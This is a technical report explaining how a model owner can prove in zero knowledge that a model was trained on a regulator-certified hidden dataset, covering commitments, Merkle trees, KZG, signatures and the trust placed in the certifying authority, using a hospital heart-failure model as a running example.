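# Proving that a model was trained on a certified dataset that stays hidden

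## The problem, the parties and the cryptographic tools

A zero-knowledge proof of training on certified data is a cryptographic method for showing outsiders that a machine-learning model was trained on a dataset approved by a trusted body, while keeping the dataset secret. It combines two much older tools. The trusted body approves the data with a digital signature, and the model's owner uses a zero-knowledge proof to demonstrate a fact about the data without revealing the data itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026), a survey of the overlap between the two fields, describes proofs of training as something researchers are still formalizing and prototyping.

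This report uses one example throughout. A hospital group holds the records of 200,000 patients. A health regulator inspects the records and certifies that they are genuine and that every patient agreed to their use in research. A company gets a copy under contract and uses it to train a model that estimates a patient's risk of heart failure. A clinic elsewhere wants to use the model, but first it wants to know that the model was trained on the certified records and not on, say, a cheaper set bought from a data broker. The clinic has no right to read the records, and the company does not want to hand over the model's weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training that make up the finished model.

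### Who sees the records

The regulator is the certifying authority. The company is both the model owner and the prover, because it has to produce the proof. The clinic is the verifier, though an auditor or a second regulator could equally fill that role. The hospital group has no further role after it hands over the data.

The authority is assumed to be honest. The company may cheat in any way its computing power allows. The clinic follows the protocol but will keep anything it learns about the records. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) makes the same assumptions for language models, except that its authority, such as a healthcare institution, owns the data as well as signing it. In other cases, the model owner collects the data and lets the authority only inspect it.

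In some work, no authority certifies the data. In *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), for example, an AI company proves to a government agency that it trained correctly on data to which it has committed. In a simpler case, the verifier has access to the training data. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) calls this auditing and uses "certification" for when the verifier lacks that access, though other authors use "auditor" for a party that sees none of the data.

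| Arrangement | Certifying authority | Model owner | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | Reads the hospital group's records | Holds a copy for training | Sees no records |
| Authority owns the data (Namazi and colleagues) | Owns and signs the data | Holds a copy for training | Sees no records |
| Model owner owns the data | Reads the owner's data | Owns the data | Sees no records |
| No authority (Sun and colleagues) | None | Owns the data | Sees no records |
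| Auditing, as Tan and colleagues use the word | None required | Owns the data | Reads the data |

### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. Its output for "hello" begins 2cf24dba in hexadecimal, and its output for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same output, so a file's hash works as its fingerprint.

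A fingerprint doesn't hide data that can be guessed, though. If the hospital group published the hash of the entry "smoker: yes", anyone could hash "smoker: yes" and "smoker: no" and see which matched. A commitment prevents this by mixing in a long random string r. One way to compute c = Commit(m; r) is to hash r followed by the message m. To open the commitment, its maker reveals m and r, and others recompute c. The scheme is *hiding* if c on its own reveals nothing about m; here, nobody can test a guess at m without r. It is *binding* if nobody can find a different message and random string that produce the same c. For a whole dataset D, the dataset commitment c_D is a value of perhaps 32 bytes that fixes all 200,000 records.

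A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The regulator signs a message with its secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature on a new message. The certificate is a short signed message that consists of c_D and the claims about the data, such as "200,000 records, consent on file for each". If someone alters one digit of c_D or one word of the claims, the check fails.

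### Zero-knowledge and succinct proofs

Suppose a prover wants to show that a public map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour, without revealing the colouring. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, commits to each region's colour separately, and sends the commitments to the verifier. The verifier picks one border. The prover opens the commitments for the two regions it separates, and the verifier checks that the colours differ. They then repeat the process with a fresh shuffle.

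An honest prover passes every round, which is called *completeness*. The protocol also has *soundness*, meaning that a prover without a valid colouring is very unlikely to pass every round. Such a prover has at least one bad border, so if the map has 100 borders, the verifier picks a bad one with a probability of at least 1 in 100 per round. The probability of passing all 2,000 rounds is then at most 0.99^2000, about two in a billion. The protocol is *zero knowledge* because the verifier sees only two different colours in random order in each round, which it could have generated without the prover, so it learns nothing from them. The binding property of the commitments stops the prover from changing colours once it knows which border the verifier picked, and the hiding property keeps the colours of the unopened regions secret.

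The claim "this map has a three-colouring" is called the statement, and the colouring is called the witness. Any claim whose witness a computer can check efficiently has a zero-knowledge proof, and "I ran this training program on these data" is such a claim. Proof systems for machine learning usually offer knowledge soundness, which is stronger than plain soundness. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the requirement that if the verifier accepts, the prover must have a valid witness, and it is not enough that one exists.

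With a zk-SNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge), the prover produces one short message that anybody can check later, instead of going through two thousand rounds of interaction with every clinic. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) defines it as a way for the prover to convince an auditor that it knows a witness, without the auditor having to rerun the computation. Succinctness and secrecy are separate properties, so a proof that is only succinct could be sound and still leak patient data. Allen and colleagues complain that people in the blockchain world often call such proofs "ZK".

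### Training as a function

Proving anything about training requires writing it as a function with a definite output, W = Train(D, settings, seed), where D is the dataset and W is the finished weights. The settings include the model's architecture, the number of steps, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the batch size and the rule for choosing the starting weights. The program derives all its random choices from the seed, which is a number. These choices include the order in which it processes the records.

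The order of the training records affects the final model. Take a model with a single weight w that starts at 0, two records with the values 1 and 3, and a rule that moves w halfway towards each record in turn. In the order 1, 3, the weight goes to 0.5 and then to 1.75. In the order 3, 1, it goes to 1.5 and then to 1.25. Both runs use the same data and settings but produce different models, so a verifier that knows only the data and settings has no single correct model to compare against.

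In 2023, *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, by Garg, Goel and colleagues, formulated the zero-knowledge proof of training (zkPoT) as a cryptographic tool in its own right. *ZKBoost* (2026) builds a zkPoT for a family of decision-tree models and uses the same three properties. An honest trainer can always produce a valid proof. Anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset and a model that the stated algorithm derives from it. The proof reveals nothing about the dataset or the model beyond the commitments.

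### The full statement

The clinic knows the regulator's public key, the dataset commitment c_D, the claims, the regulator's signature, the settings, the seed, and a commitment c_W to the model's weights. The company has to prove that it knows a dataset D, weights W and random strings r_D and r_W such that

1. c_D = Commit(D; r_D);
2. the regulator's signature on (c_D, claims) is valid;
3. W = Train(D, settings, seed);
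4. c_W = Commit(W; r_W).

Clause 1 ties the certificate to the training run. Without it, the company could show the regulator's signature on c_D but feed the broker's data into Train, and both halves of the proof would still be correct. A non-binding commitment would allow the same substitution, because the company could open c_D to any dataset.

The words "it knows" are needed because some commitment schemes hide perfectly, which means that for every c_D and every dataset of the right size, a matching random string exists, even though nobody can compute it. Under such a scheme, "there exists a D to which c_D commits" is true of every dataset of that size. Clause 1 therefore constrains the company only if the proof has knowledge soundness, because binding guarantees that the company cannot *know* openings to two different datasets.

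Clause 2 brings in the authority. Without this clause, the company could invent 200,000 patients, commit to their data and train on it honestly. The regulator must sign the commitment and the claims together. If it signed them separately, a company with two certified datasets, one with consent and one without, could pair the claims about the first with the data from the second. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the link is more detailed because the trainer exports a manifest that ties the data sources, preprocessing code and eligibility rules to the dataset commitment.

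Clause 3 connects the data with the model, but its guarantee depends on the training settings. If the company can choose the learning rate secretly, it can set the rate to zero and start from weights already trained on the broker's data. Train then returns those weights unchanged, whatever D contains. The clinic therefore has to know the settings, including the starting weights. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the verifier checks the proof against the starting state and the agreed procedure as well as against c_D.

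The seed needs similar care, because a company that can choose it freely can train many times with different seeds and present the run that suits it best. Garg and colleagues point out that the verifier can supply the randomness. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) instead have the trainer verifiably commit to the seed in advance.

Without clause 4, clause 3 would be empty, because Train always returns some W. The statement "there is a W that results from training on D" therefore holds for every dataset and concerns no model in particular. The commitment c_W identifies one model. When the clinic later sends in a patient's data and gets back a risk score, the company can attach a proof of inference, which shows that the model committed to in c_W computed that score. If the company is willing to publish its weights, W becomes a public input,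 and the clinic can compare the model it uses with W directly.

Clauses 1, 3 and 4 involve secrets, so they belong inside the zero-knowledge proof. Clause 2 involves no secrets as long as c_D, the claims and the signature are public, so the clinic can check it outside the proof with the regulator's public key. Earlier work on signed data shows that keeping the signature check out of the proof greatly reduces the computation needed.

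### From signed meter readings to trained models

Backes, Barbosa and colleagues (2014) worked out the three-party setting in *ADSNARK* before anyone applied it to training. A trusted source signs data, a prover holds the data and computes something from them, and a verifier learns the result but not the data. In one of their examples, a wearable sensor signs its measurements, and the wearer computes an insurance premium from them and proves to the insurer that the premium is correct. In another, an electricity meter signs its readings and the customer computes the bill. In a financial audit, the official bookkeeper signs the accounts and thereby takes responsibility for any wrongdoing in them.

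Besides integrity and privacy, they wanted checking a result to take much less work than computing it, and the source to be able to sign without knowing what anyone would later compute. This last requirement lets the regulator in the running example certify the records before anybody has designed a model.

Unlike in an ordinary zero-knowledge proof, the verifier here does not know what the statement is about. In the colouring example, the map is now secret. The source has signed it, and the prover must show that this particular map has a three-colouring, since a proof about any other map does not count. Backes and colleagues therefore define soundness against two kinds of fraud: a proof that relies on a value the source never signed, and a proof of a false result about values it did sign. In the running example, the first would be training on uncertified records, and the second would be presenting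 other weights as the output of training on certified ones.

The obvious construction puts the signature check inside the succinct proof. The prover shows that it knows the values, a valid signature on each, and a correct computation on them. This is secure but slow, because these proof systems represent every computation as additions and multiplications over a finite field, and signature checks require many of these operations. A single SHA-1 hash, which is one part of some signature checks, takes about 24,000 multiplications. Backes and colleagues estimate that checking one signature takes at least 1,000 multiplications, and they call that estimate optimistic.

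Their own system avoids the translation with a tag that respects arithmetic. The source holds a secret number κ and gives each value x the tag μ = φ + κx, where φ is a pseudorandom number that it derives from the value's label (which might be the meter and the hour of the reading). For two values,

μ₁ + μ₂ = (φ₁ + φ₂) + κ(x₁ + x₂),

and the same holds for any weighted sum. A prover who does not know κ can therefore compute the right tag for a weighted sum of genuine values, and cannot compute one for a false sum. In the proof system on which they built, the verifier's own work with the input values consists of exactly such a weighted sum. The prover can take this step over, now that the verifier may not see the values, and attach the tag as evidence that it used the signed ones. Further steps randomize the sum so that it gives nothing away, and add an ordinary signature so that verifiers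 without κ can check the result too.

They compared the two designs on a computation with 50,000 multiplications and 1,000 signed inputs. The prover's time fell from 491 seconds to 20, and its stored key shrank from 319 megabytes to 16. But when anyone may check the proof, not just holders of the secret key, the proof grew from 0.3 kilobytes to 126 and the checking time rose from 0.062 seconds to 0.61. Fiore and Tucker (2022) later extended the idea to continuous streams of signed data in *Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs on Signed Data with Applications to Verifiable Computation*, with government statistics on large healthcare databases as one use. For the sliding-window statistics they tested, their prover was 15 to 1,300 times faster than one built on Marlin, a general-purpose proof system.

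Because of these figures, clause 2 uses one signature on c_D, checked outside the proof. If the regulator signed every record separately and the company checked the signatures inside its proof, 200,000 records at 1,000 multiplications each would take 200 million multiplications, before counting any of the training. The single signature does require the company to show inside the proof that c_D commits to the data it used, so the choice of commitment scheme largely determines how much computation clause 1 needs.

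Training a model takes far more computation than calculating an electricity bill, and proofs of training began to appear in significant numbers only from 2023, with work by Garg and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues. The computation these proofs require has held them back since. *Training Witnesses* (2026), which proposes a less demanding method based on sampling, describes several existing cryptographic proofs as computationally intensive and restricted to tiny architectures.

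### What a signature or a training proof leaves unproved

A certificate without a training proof establishes only clause 2. The company may hold a valid certificate and still train on the broker's data, or on a mixture of that and the certified data. It doesn't even need to have the certified records, because c_D and the signature are public. A competitor that has never seen a patient file can put both on its website.

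A training proof without a certificate establishes clauses 1, 3 and 4. The clinic then knows that the model came from the dataset behind c_D, but not what that dataset is. Luck and colleagues point out that, in general, a proof of honest training does not certify data that the provider itself chose. Much of the literature leaves out the certificate deliberately. Tan and colleagues assume that someone has already authenticated the dataset, place forged datasets outside their threat model, and observe that earlier proofs of training rest on the same assumption. They leave the authentication to outside checks, trusted sources or additional proofs. Garg and colleagues mention a signature on the data commitment as one way to authenticate the dataset, but omit the details because such measures add so little overhead compared with the proof of training.

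Checking one signature is trivial next to proving millions of arithmetic steps. But the signature is the only part of the statement that brings in anything from outside the computation, and it carries only the signer's authority. Allen and colleagues make a similar point about oracles, which are programs that fetch web data in a verifiable way. An oracle can guarantee that a weather report came from a given site, but not that it is raining. Clause 2 likewise establishes only that the regulator signed those claims about those records, and whether the records are right depends on how well the regulator checked them.

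## Committing to a dataset without publishing it

The company could commit to the hospital records by putting them in one file, adding a random string and hashing the result. That would satisfy clause 1, but to show that a particular record is in the file, the company would have to reveal the whole file, and after any correction it would have to hash everything again. Most systems therefore hash each record separately and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree, whose top hash, the root, commits to all the records.

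### From records to a root

The regulator and the company first have to agree on an exact encoding, including units, decimals and the order of the fields, because "81 kg" and "81.0 kg" have unrelated hashes. Fields also need fixed lengths or marked boundaries. Otherwise, patient 12 with 3 admissions and patient 1 with 23 admissions both become "123".

The encoding also determines what the commitment covers. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) includes the label in each hash, along with the sample's ID and file hashes. This matters because relabelling 48 truck recordings as cars, 0.5% of a vehicle-sound dataset, made the trained model mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. With the label in the hash, relabelling even one recording changes the root. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* adds each example's source, licence and a hash of its preprocessing. By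 contrast, the dataset root in the training ledger of *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) covers only the document IDs, so someone could rewrite every document without changing the root.

Next, the company draws a random string sᵢ, called a salt, for each record and computes the leaf Lᵢ = H(0, sᵢ, recordᵢ), where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. It then hashes the leaves in pairs, N₁₂ = H(1, L₁, L₂), hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. For eight records, this takes 8 leaf hashes and 7 inner ones:

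```
                  root
             /            \
        N1234              N5678
        /    \             /    \
     N12      N34       N56      N78
     / \      / \       / \      / \
   L1   L2  L3   L4   L5   L6  L7   L8
```

The 0 or 1 at the start of each input distinguishes records from inner nodes. Without this prefix, the company could pass off the string N₁₂N₃₄ as a single record, because its hash would be N₁₂₃₄. The Certificate Transparency library on pkg.go.dev (2025), which supports public logs of website certificates, uses the same two prefixes for this reason.

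Xu and colleagues duplicate the last node when a level of the tree has an odd number of nodes, so the dataset a, b, c has the same root as a, b, c, c. A duplicated record can change the trained model, so the commitment must also specify the number of records. In the running example, the regulator signs "200,000 records" together with the root in the certificate.

Finally, the company publishes the root as c_D. Dahme suggests putting it in an append-only log, so that no one can replace it without leaving a trace.

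### Proving that a record is included

Suppose an auditor wants to check that record 3 is in the dataset. The company sends the record, its salt s₃ and three sibling hashes: L₄, N₁₂ and N₅₆₇₈. The auditor computes

1. L₃ = H(0, s₃, record₃)
2. N₃₄ = H(1, L₃, L₄)
3. N₁₂₃₄ = H(1, N₁₂, N₃₄)
4. root = H(1, N₁₂₃₄, N₅₆₇₈)

and compares the result with c_D. To pass this check with a different record, the company would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

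The three hashes form what *PrivaDE* (2025), a design for data marketplaces, calls an authentication path. In a tree with n leaves, each path has log₂(n) hashes, rounded up. For 200,000 records that is 18 hashes, or 576 bytes, and doubling the number of records adds one hash.

This check reveals record 3 to the auditor. A training proof can instead show in zero knowledge that the record and its path lead to c_D, while keeping both secret. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* supports both options. In its public mode, the verifier recomputes which examples belong to each batch, and the trainer reveals their paths. Its private mode also hides the positions.

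### Why each record needs a salt

The proof for record 3 contains L₄, the hash of another patient's record. Suppose there were no salts and record 4 consisted of a date of birth, a sex and one of 1,000 diagnoses. A century has about 36,500 dates, so only 73 million such records are possible. A laptop can hash them all in about a minute, and the one that produces L₄ is that patient's record. Publishing only the root makes this harder, but someone who knows seven of the eight records can still test guesses about the eighth.

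Digital credentials use salts for the same reason. Under IETF's *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, an internet standard for such credentials, the holder reveals a salt only together with its value. According to OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *selective disclosure mechanics*, the salts must be random, at least 128 bits long and different for each value. If all 200,000 patients' records used the same salt, opening record 3 would reveal that salt, and the attack on record 4 would work again.

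Some published designs omit the salts. Xu and colleagues add a random value when they commit to a model, but hash documents without one. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also has no salt in its leaf formula, so in public mode each revealed path includes the hash of a neighbouring example, and anyone who sees the path can check guesses about that example against the hash.

### Proving that a record is absent

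Suppose patient 433 has withdrawn consent, and the auditor wants proof that the company's dataset doesn't include that patient. The company can sort the leaves by patient number. If the eight patients are 104, 219, 347, 350, 502, 611, 768 and 990, it opens the fourth and fifth leaves, which contain 350 and 502. These are next to each other, so there is no leaf between them that could contain 433.

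The argument fails if the leaves aren't sorted. A company that had put patient 433 in the last position could still open 350 and 502 as adjacent leaves. So either the regulator has to check the order of the whole list before it signs, or the company has to prove the order in a zero-knowledge proof. The method also reveals two other patients' numbers.

*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at TU Delft, avoids both problems with zero-knowledge sets, a construction by Micali, Rabin and Kilian. Each possible key has a fixed position in a tree with 2¹²⁸ leaves, so the verifier doesn't need to check that the entries are sorted. The committer builds only the branches that lead to real entries. Where an empty region begins, it places a commitment that it can later open to any value. When someone asks about an absent key, the committer opens the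 real branch as far as it goes and then makes up the rest of the path, down to a leaf containing 0, which no real entry produces. It cannot do this for a key that is present, because the commitments above real entries are binding. The verifier learns whether the key is present and nothing about the other entries.

All these methods test only for exact matches. If the company changes a patient's weight from 81.0 to 81.1 kg, the record has a new hash, and the company can truthfully prove that the original record is absent. Searching by patient number would catch this change unless the company also gave the patient a new number. For text, a paraphrase or even an extra comma defeats the test.

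A test for near-duplicates requires computing on the records themselves. In ZkAudit, a system described by Allen and colleagues, the model provider first commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later request the result of any function F on the committed data. F could count the records within a certain distance of patient 433's. The provider would then have to prove 200,000 comparisons, and the auditor would have to decide what distance makes a record a near-duplicate.

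### Polynomial commitments

A polynomial commitment treats the dataset as a list of numbers. For example, the polynomial f(X) = X² − X + 5 has the values 5, 7 and 11 at X = 1, 2 and 3, so committing to f commits to the list 5, 7, 11.

The best-known scheme is KZG, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg. In what follows, [a] denotes a fixed point on an elliptic curve multiplied by the number a. Anyone can add such points, but nobody can feasibly recover a from [a]. A one-time setup picks a secret number τ and publishes [1], [τ], [τ²] and so on. The company combines these points into the commitment C = [f(τ)] without learning τ.

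To prove that the second number is 7, the company uses the fact that f(2) = 7 exactly when X − 2 divides f(X) − 7. Here

f(X) − 7 = X² − X − 2 = (X − 2)(X + 1),

so the company sends [τ + 1] as the proof. The verifier uses a pairing, an operation that can check one multiplication of hidden numbers, to confirm that f(τ) − 7 = (τ − 2)(τ + 1). If the company claimed that the second number was 8, the division would leave a remainder. It would then need the point [(f(τ) − 8)/(τ − 2)], which it cannot compute without knowing τ.

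The commitment and the proof are each one group element, or 48 bytes on the curve Sharma uses, however long the list is. But anyone who knows τ can compute the fraction above and open C to any value. In practice, many parties generate τ together, and the setup is safe if at least one of them deletes its share. Some other polynomial commitments need no trusted setup, but their proofs are larger.

Plain KZG is binding but not hiding. The same list always gives the same C, so an outsider can test guesses about the list, just as with unsalted hashes. Mixing in a random polynomial prevents this.

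### Multiset hashes

An incremental or multiset hash turns each salted record into a number and multiplies the numbers modulo a large prime. For example, with the prime 101 and three records that map to 7, 20 and 33, the product is 4,620, which leaves a remainder of 75 when divided by 101. The company can withdraw the second record without touching the others by dividing 75 by 20 modulo 101. The result is 29, which is also the remainder of 7 × 33. PAL*M, a system based on trusted hardware, uses such a hash to track the integrity of large datasets.

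A plain multiset hash is the same whatever order the records are in, which is a drawback for a training proof because the order affects the model. Besides fixing the shuffling seed, the company would have to prove that it started from an agreed order, such as by patient number, because the seed only determines how the starting list is shuffled. The hash also has no short membership proofs.

| | Merkle tree | KZG | Multiset hash |
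|---|---|---|---|
| Published value | One hash | One group element | One large number |
| Membership proof for 200,000 records | 18 hashes | One group element | No short proof |
| Trusted setup | No | Yes | No |
| Fixes the order of records | Yes | Yes | No |
| Work to replace one record | One leaf and 18 inner hashes | One group multiplication and one addition | One division and one multiplication |

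### Which commitment suits a training proof

To prove clause 1, the company has to show inside the proof that the data it trained on match c_D. With a Merkle tree, it has to prove that the hashes were computed correctly. SHA-256 rearranges and combines individual bits, so the company has to split every word into bits and show that each is 0 or 1 before it can express the hash as additions and multiplications. A tree over 200,000 records contains about 400,000 hashes. Even at 24,000 multiplications per hash, the figure Backes and colleagues gave for the older SHA-1, proving the whole tree would take nearly 10 billion multiplications.

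*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* uses hash functions designed for proof systems, such as Poseidon, which are built from additions and multiplications. A Poseidon hash of two values takes a few hundred multiplications, so the same tree would need roughly 100 million. But cryptographers have had far less time to look for weaknesses in Poseidon than in SHA-256.

If the company trains on only a few records, it can prove a separate path for each, which takes 19 hashes including the leaf. Beyond about 21,000 paths, rebuilding the whole tree once inside the proof takes fewer hashes.

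Polynomial commitments avoid most of the hashing. Many proof systems already represent their secret inputs as polynomials, so they can work directly with a committed column of data. With KZG, checking sums over the dataset also takes little computation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* therefore uses a Merkle tree for the examples and a KZG or Pedersen commitment (another scheme based on group elements) for counters that enforce quotas, such as limits on the mix of languages.

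Linking a proof to a commitment made outside it can still take a lot of computation. *Artemis* (2024) addresses this for proofs of inference, where the commitment is to the model's weights. Earlier ways of checking the commitment added so much computation that such proofs were impractical for all but the smallest models. *Artemis* reduces this overhead and needs no trusted setup. The company faces the same kind of check in clause 1, but for data instead of weights.

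A Poseidon tree or a hiding polynomial commitment would therefore suit the clinic best. If the regulator prefers SHA-256 for its own archive, the company can publish a SHA-256 commitment as well, but it must prove at least once that both commit to the same records.

### Adding and withdrawing records

When a record in a Merkle tree changes, the company recomputes its leaf and the hashes above it. In the eight-record tree, a change to record 3 affects L₃, N₃₄, N₁₂₃₄ and the root. Every other record's membership proof then needs one hash replaced, such as N₃₄ for record 1 and N₁₂₃₄ for record 7.

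To withdraw a record, the company can replace its leaf with an "empty" marker, which takes the same work as any other change to a single leaf. If the company instead deleted the leaf and closed the gap, every later record would move, and the company would have to recompute all the hashes that depend on them. Inserting a record into a sorted tree causes the same problem unless the company has left gaps between records.

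If the company only adds records, it can show that it has not changed the old ones. Suppose the dataset grows from eight records to twelve. The old root becomes the left child of the new root, so an auditor who knows the old root needs only one more hash to check the new root. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft standard for website certificates, calls this a consistency proof. The regulator would then have to inspect only the four new records.

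To update a KZG commitment, the company adds a multiple of one precomputed point for each changed number, but the setup limits the length of the list. If the commitment has no fresh randomness, outsiders can use the difference between the old and new commitments to test guesses about what changed.

Any update to the dataset produces a new c_D, which the old certificate does not cover, so the regulator has to sign again. The existing model was still trained on the old dataset, so replacing patient 433's leaf doesn't remove that patient's influence on the weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* points out that a company that later makes its model "unlearn" some data has to update or invalidate the old proofs.

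### Comparing two hidden datasets

Sharma uses several of these tools in a protocol for a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training a credit model on stolen customer records. The bank wants to convince an auditor, but handing over its customer file might break European data protection law.

The bank first commits to its records as a zero-knowledge set. Before training, the company publishes a KZG commitment to each column of its own data, such as the credit limits of all customers, and one to each row, which holds a single customer's data. It uses the column commitments to prove each training step. A row commitment depends only on the customer's data and the public setup, so the bank and the company get the same 48-byte commitment for the same customer without communicating.

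The bank then looks up the company's row commitments in its own set and sends the auditor a proof of membership or non-membership for each. The auditor learns which positions in the training data hold records of the bank's customers, but doesn't see the records themselves. The hospital group could use the same protocol to confirm that every record the company used is approved.

Sharma tested the comparison on Taiwanese credit-card data, with 4,096 records on each side and overlaps from 5% to 100%. The auditor classified every record correctly. All the proofs in the test were honest, so the test didn't measure resistance to cheating. For that, Sharma relies on a mathematical argument. Each proof takes up about 20 kilobytes, so the proofs for 200,000 patients would total about 4 gigabytes. Sharma's timings range from 3.7 to 11.5 milliseconds per record.

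The training proof covers linear and logistic regression, with public weights. Sharma benchmarked it on at most 256 records, the most the prototype's trusted setup supported. At that size and with 23 features, one step of logistic regression took 3.1 seconds to prove and half a second to check. Sharma estimates that proving a step on the full 30,000 records would take six minutes, or about ten hours for 100 steps. The prototype generates its setup from fixed seeds, so anyone with the code could recompute τ and forge openings, and a real deployment would need a setup that keeps τ secret.

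The most serious gap is that no proof links the column commitments to the row commitments. The company could train on the stolen records, commit to them in the columns, and fill the list of rows with harmless data. The training proof would be valid, and the auditor would find no overlap. Sharma assumes the company doesn't do this, and names such a proof as the top priority for future work.

The row commitments also have no salt, so outsiders can test guesses about customers whose records have few possible values. Sharma suggests blinding the commitments with randomness, but the bank and the company would then get different values for the same customer, and the comparison would fail. They could share a secret key if they trusted each other, but they don't, because the bank suspects the company of theft.

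Finally, the comparison finds only exact matches. If a thief slightly changes one bill amount per customer, every row commitment changes, and the bank's own proofs will show that none of these customers are in its file.

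## What the authority checks, signs and is trusted for

A commitment to 200,000 invented patients looks just like a commitment to 200,000 real ones. To tell them apart, the clinic has only the regulator's certificate, which in the running example might contain these fields:

| Field | Example | Risk if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset commitment | c_D, hash function, record encoding, "200,000 records" | The claims could accompany any dataset |
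| Source | "Cardiology records of the hospital group, 2015–2025" | The clinic can't judge whether the patients resemble its own |
| Consent | "500 randomly chosen consent forms checked, none missing" | The company may have no right to the records |
| Licence | "May be used to train commercial diagnostic models" | The patients agreed to research, but not to this use |
| Quality tests | "No duplicate patients; a second doctor confirmed 970 of 1,000 diagnoses" | The records may be genuine but useless |
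| Version | "Version 3, replaces version 2" | The company can keep using a version from before some patients withdrew |
| Dates | "Issued 1 March 2026, expires 1 March 2028" | An old inspection counts forever |
| Issuer | Name, key number, address of the revocation list | The clinic can't find the right key or learn of a withdrawal |
| Signature | Covers all the fields above | Anyone could edit them |

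The claims need careful wording because "Consent on file for every patient" could mean either that the regulator saw 200,000 forms or that the hospital group said it had them. The version in the table is more modest, but the clinic can work out how strong it is. If 0.6% of the patients, or 1,200 people, had no form, a random sample of 500 would still include none of them about 5% of the time.

Existing formats for signed dataset records cover only some of these fields. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) gives each dataset a signed manifest with an identifier, the location of the master copy, the file encoding, pointers to any source datasets, a copyright line and hashes of the data. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) includes version numbers, access times and licences. Neither format lists consent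 or an expiry date. In the first format, the dataset's creator signs the manifest, so the signature confirms where the data came from, but no independent party has inspected the data.

Safronov and colleagues also present their format as a way to detect poisoned data, meaning records planted to make the model misbehave. But a signed hash only reveals changes made after the signing, so a file that already contained planted records still passes the check. Safronov and colleagues themselves warn that "trusted" does not necessarily mean "secure".

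### Matching the commitment to the inspected records

Suppose the company shows the regulator the hospital records and hands over a 32-byte value, c_D, that it computed from the data broker's set instead. The regulator spends six months on the records, finds them in order and signs. Every later check succeeds, because the signature is valid, the company can open c_D, and it did train on the broker's data. The clinic can't notice the switch, because c_D is a hiding commitment and doesn't reveal which dataset it was computed from.

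The regulator therefore has to compute, or at least recompute, c_D itself. In the system of Namazi and colleagues, the authority builds the hash tree and signs its root together with a description of the data. A regulator that doesn't own the data can ask for the records, the salts and the encoding, and rebuild the tree. An ordinary laptop can compute the roughly 400,000 SHA-256 hashes in less than a second. The regulator should use its own software, since a program from the company could be written to display any root.

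If the company refuses to hand over all the records, the regulator can inspect a sample. It first takes c_D, then picks positions at random, and the company reveals those records with their Merkle paths. The order matters because a company that knew the positions in advance could put good records there and bad ones everywhere else. In the attack that Dahme tested, false labels on 0.5% of the recordings were enough to ruin the model for trucks. If 0.5% of the hospital records were false, a sample of 600 would contain at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.995^600, or about 95%, though the regulator would still have to recognize it as false. If only 100 records were false, the probability would fall to 26%.

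Companies rarely train on raw records. They convert units, fill in missing values and drop incomplete entries, which produces a different dataset with a different commitment. Either the regulator certifies the processed version too, or the company proves in zero knowledge that an agreed program turned the first dataset into the second. Stokes and colleagues use signed pointers to link a processed dataset to its sources. These pointers don't prove that the conversion went as described, so a verifier has to trust the signer.

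### What happens when the authority fails

The clinic relies most on the regulator to inspect honestly and competently. If the regulator takes a bribe or overlooks a forged batch, the company can produce a valid proof that it trained on bad data. If doubts arise later, a court can still order the company to open the commitment c_D, and the company cannot substitute better records.

Garg and colleagues point out that auditors have typically been for-profit organizations paid by the companies they audit, a conflict of interest that can influence the inspection. They present proofs about the data as a way to avoid this conflict.

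The regulator also has to keep its signing key secret. Anyone who steals it can certify any dataset without inspecting it. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a prototype platform that trains models and signs a record of the data and settings, uses a single key pair for everything it signs, so one theft would compromise every record. Cancelling a stolen key also casts doubt on the honest certificates signed with it, because forgeries look identical. Dates in the certificates don't help, since a thief can write any date. Stokes and colleagues therefore also publish manifests in a ledger that preserves the order of publication. If the regulator does the same, the clinic can keep accepting certificates that entered the ledger before the theft.

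The regulator also has to keep the records confidential. A leak would harm the patients, but it wouldn't weaken the proof, because the company still couldn't pass off other data as certified. A leak of the salts alone would be less serious, although it would let outsiders test guesses about the records against any leaf hashes they have seen.

Finally, the regulator has to withdraw certificates that turn out to be wrong, and the clinic has to find out. A digital signature stays valid even after the certificate is withdrawn, so the clinic needs to check a current, signed revocation list. If the regulator is slow to update the list, or an attacker blocks access to it, the clinic will accept a certificate that it should reject. Certificates that last only a few weeks limit this danger, but the regulator has to keep reissuing them. Namazi and colleagues hide the signed description from the user,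 which rules out a simple lookup, so the company would have to prove in zero knowledge that its certificate isn't on the list.

A training proof does not show when the model was trained, so it cannot show whether the certificate was still valid at the time. If the certificate expires on 1 March 2028 and the company trains a model in June 2028, the proof looks the same as if the company had trained it a year earlier. To prevent backdating, the company can publish the model commitment c_W in a public log before the expiry date.

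The certificate should also state what a withdrawal means for existing models. If the regulator discovers that half the consent forms are forged, the clinic will probably want to stop using the model, but if a licence runs out, forbidding further training may be enough.

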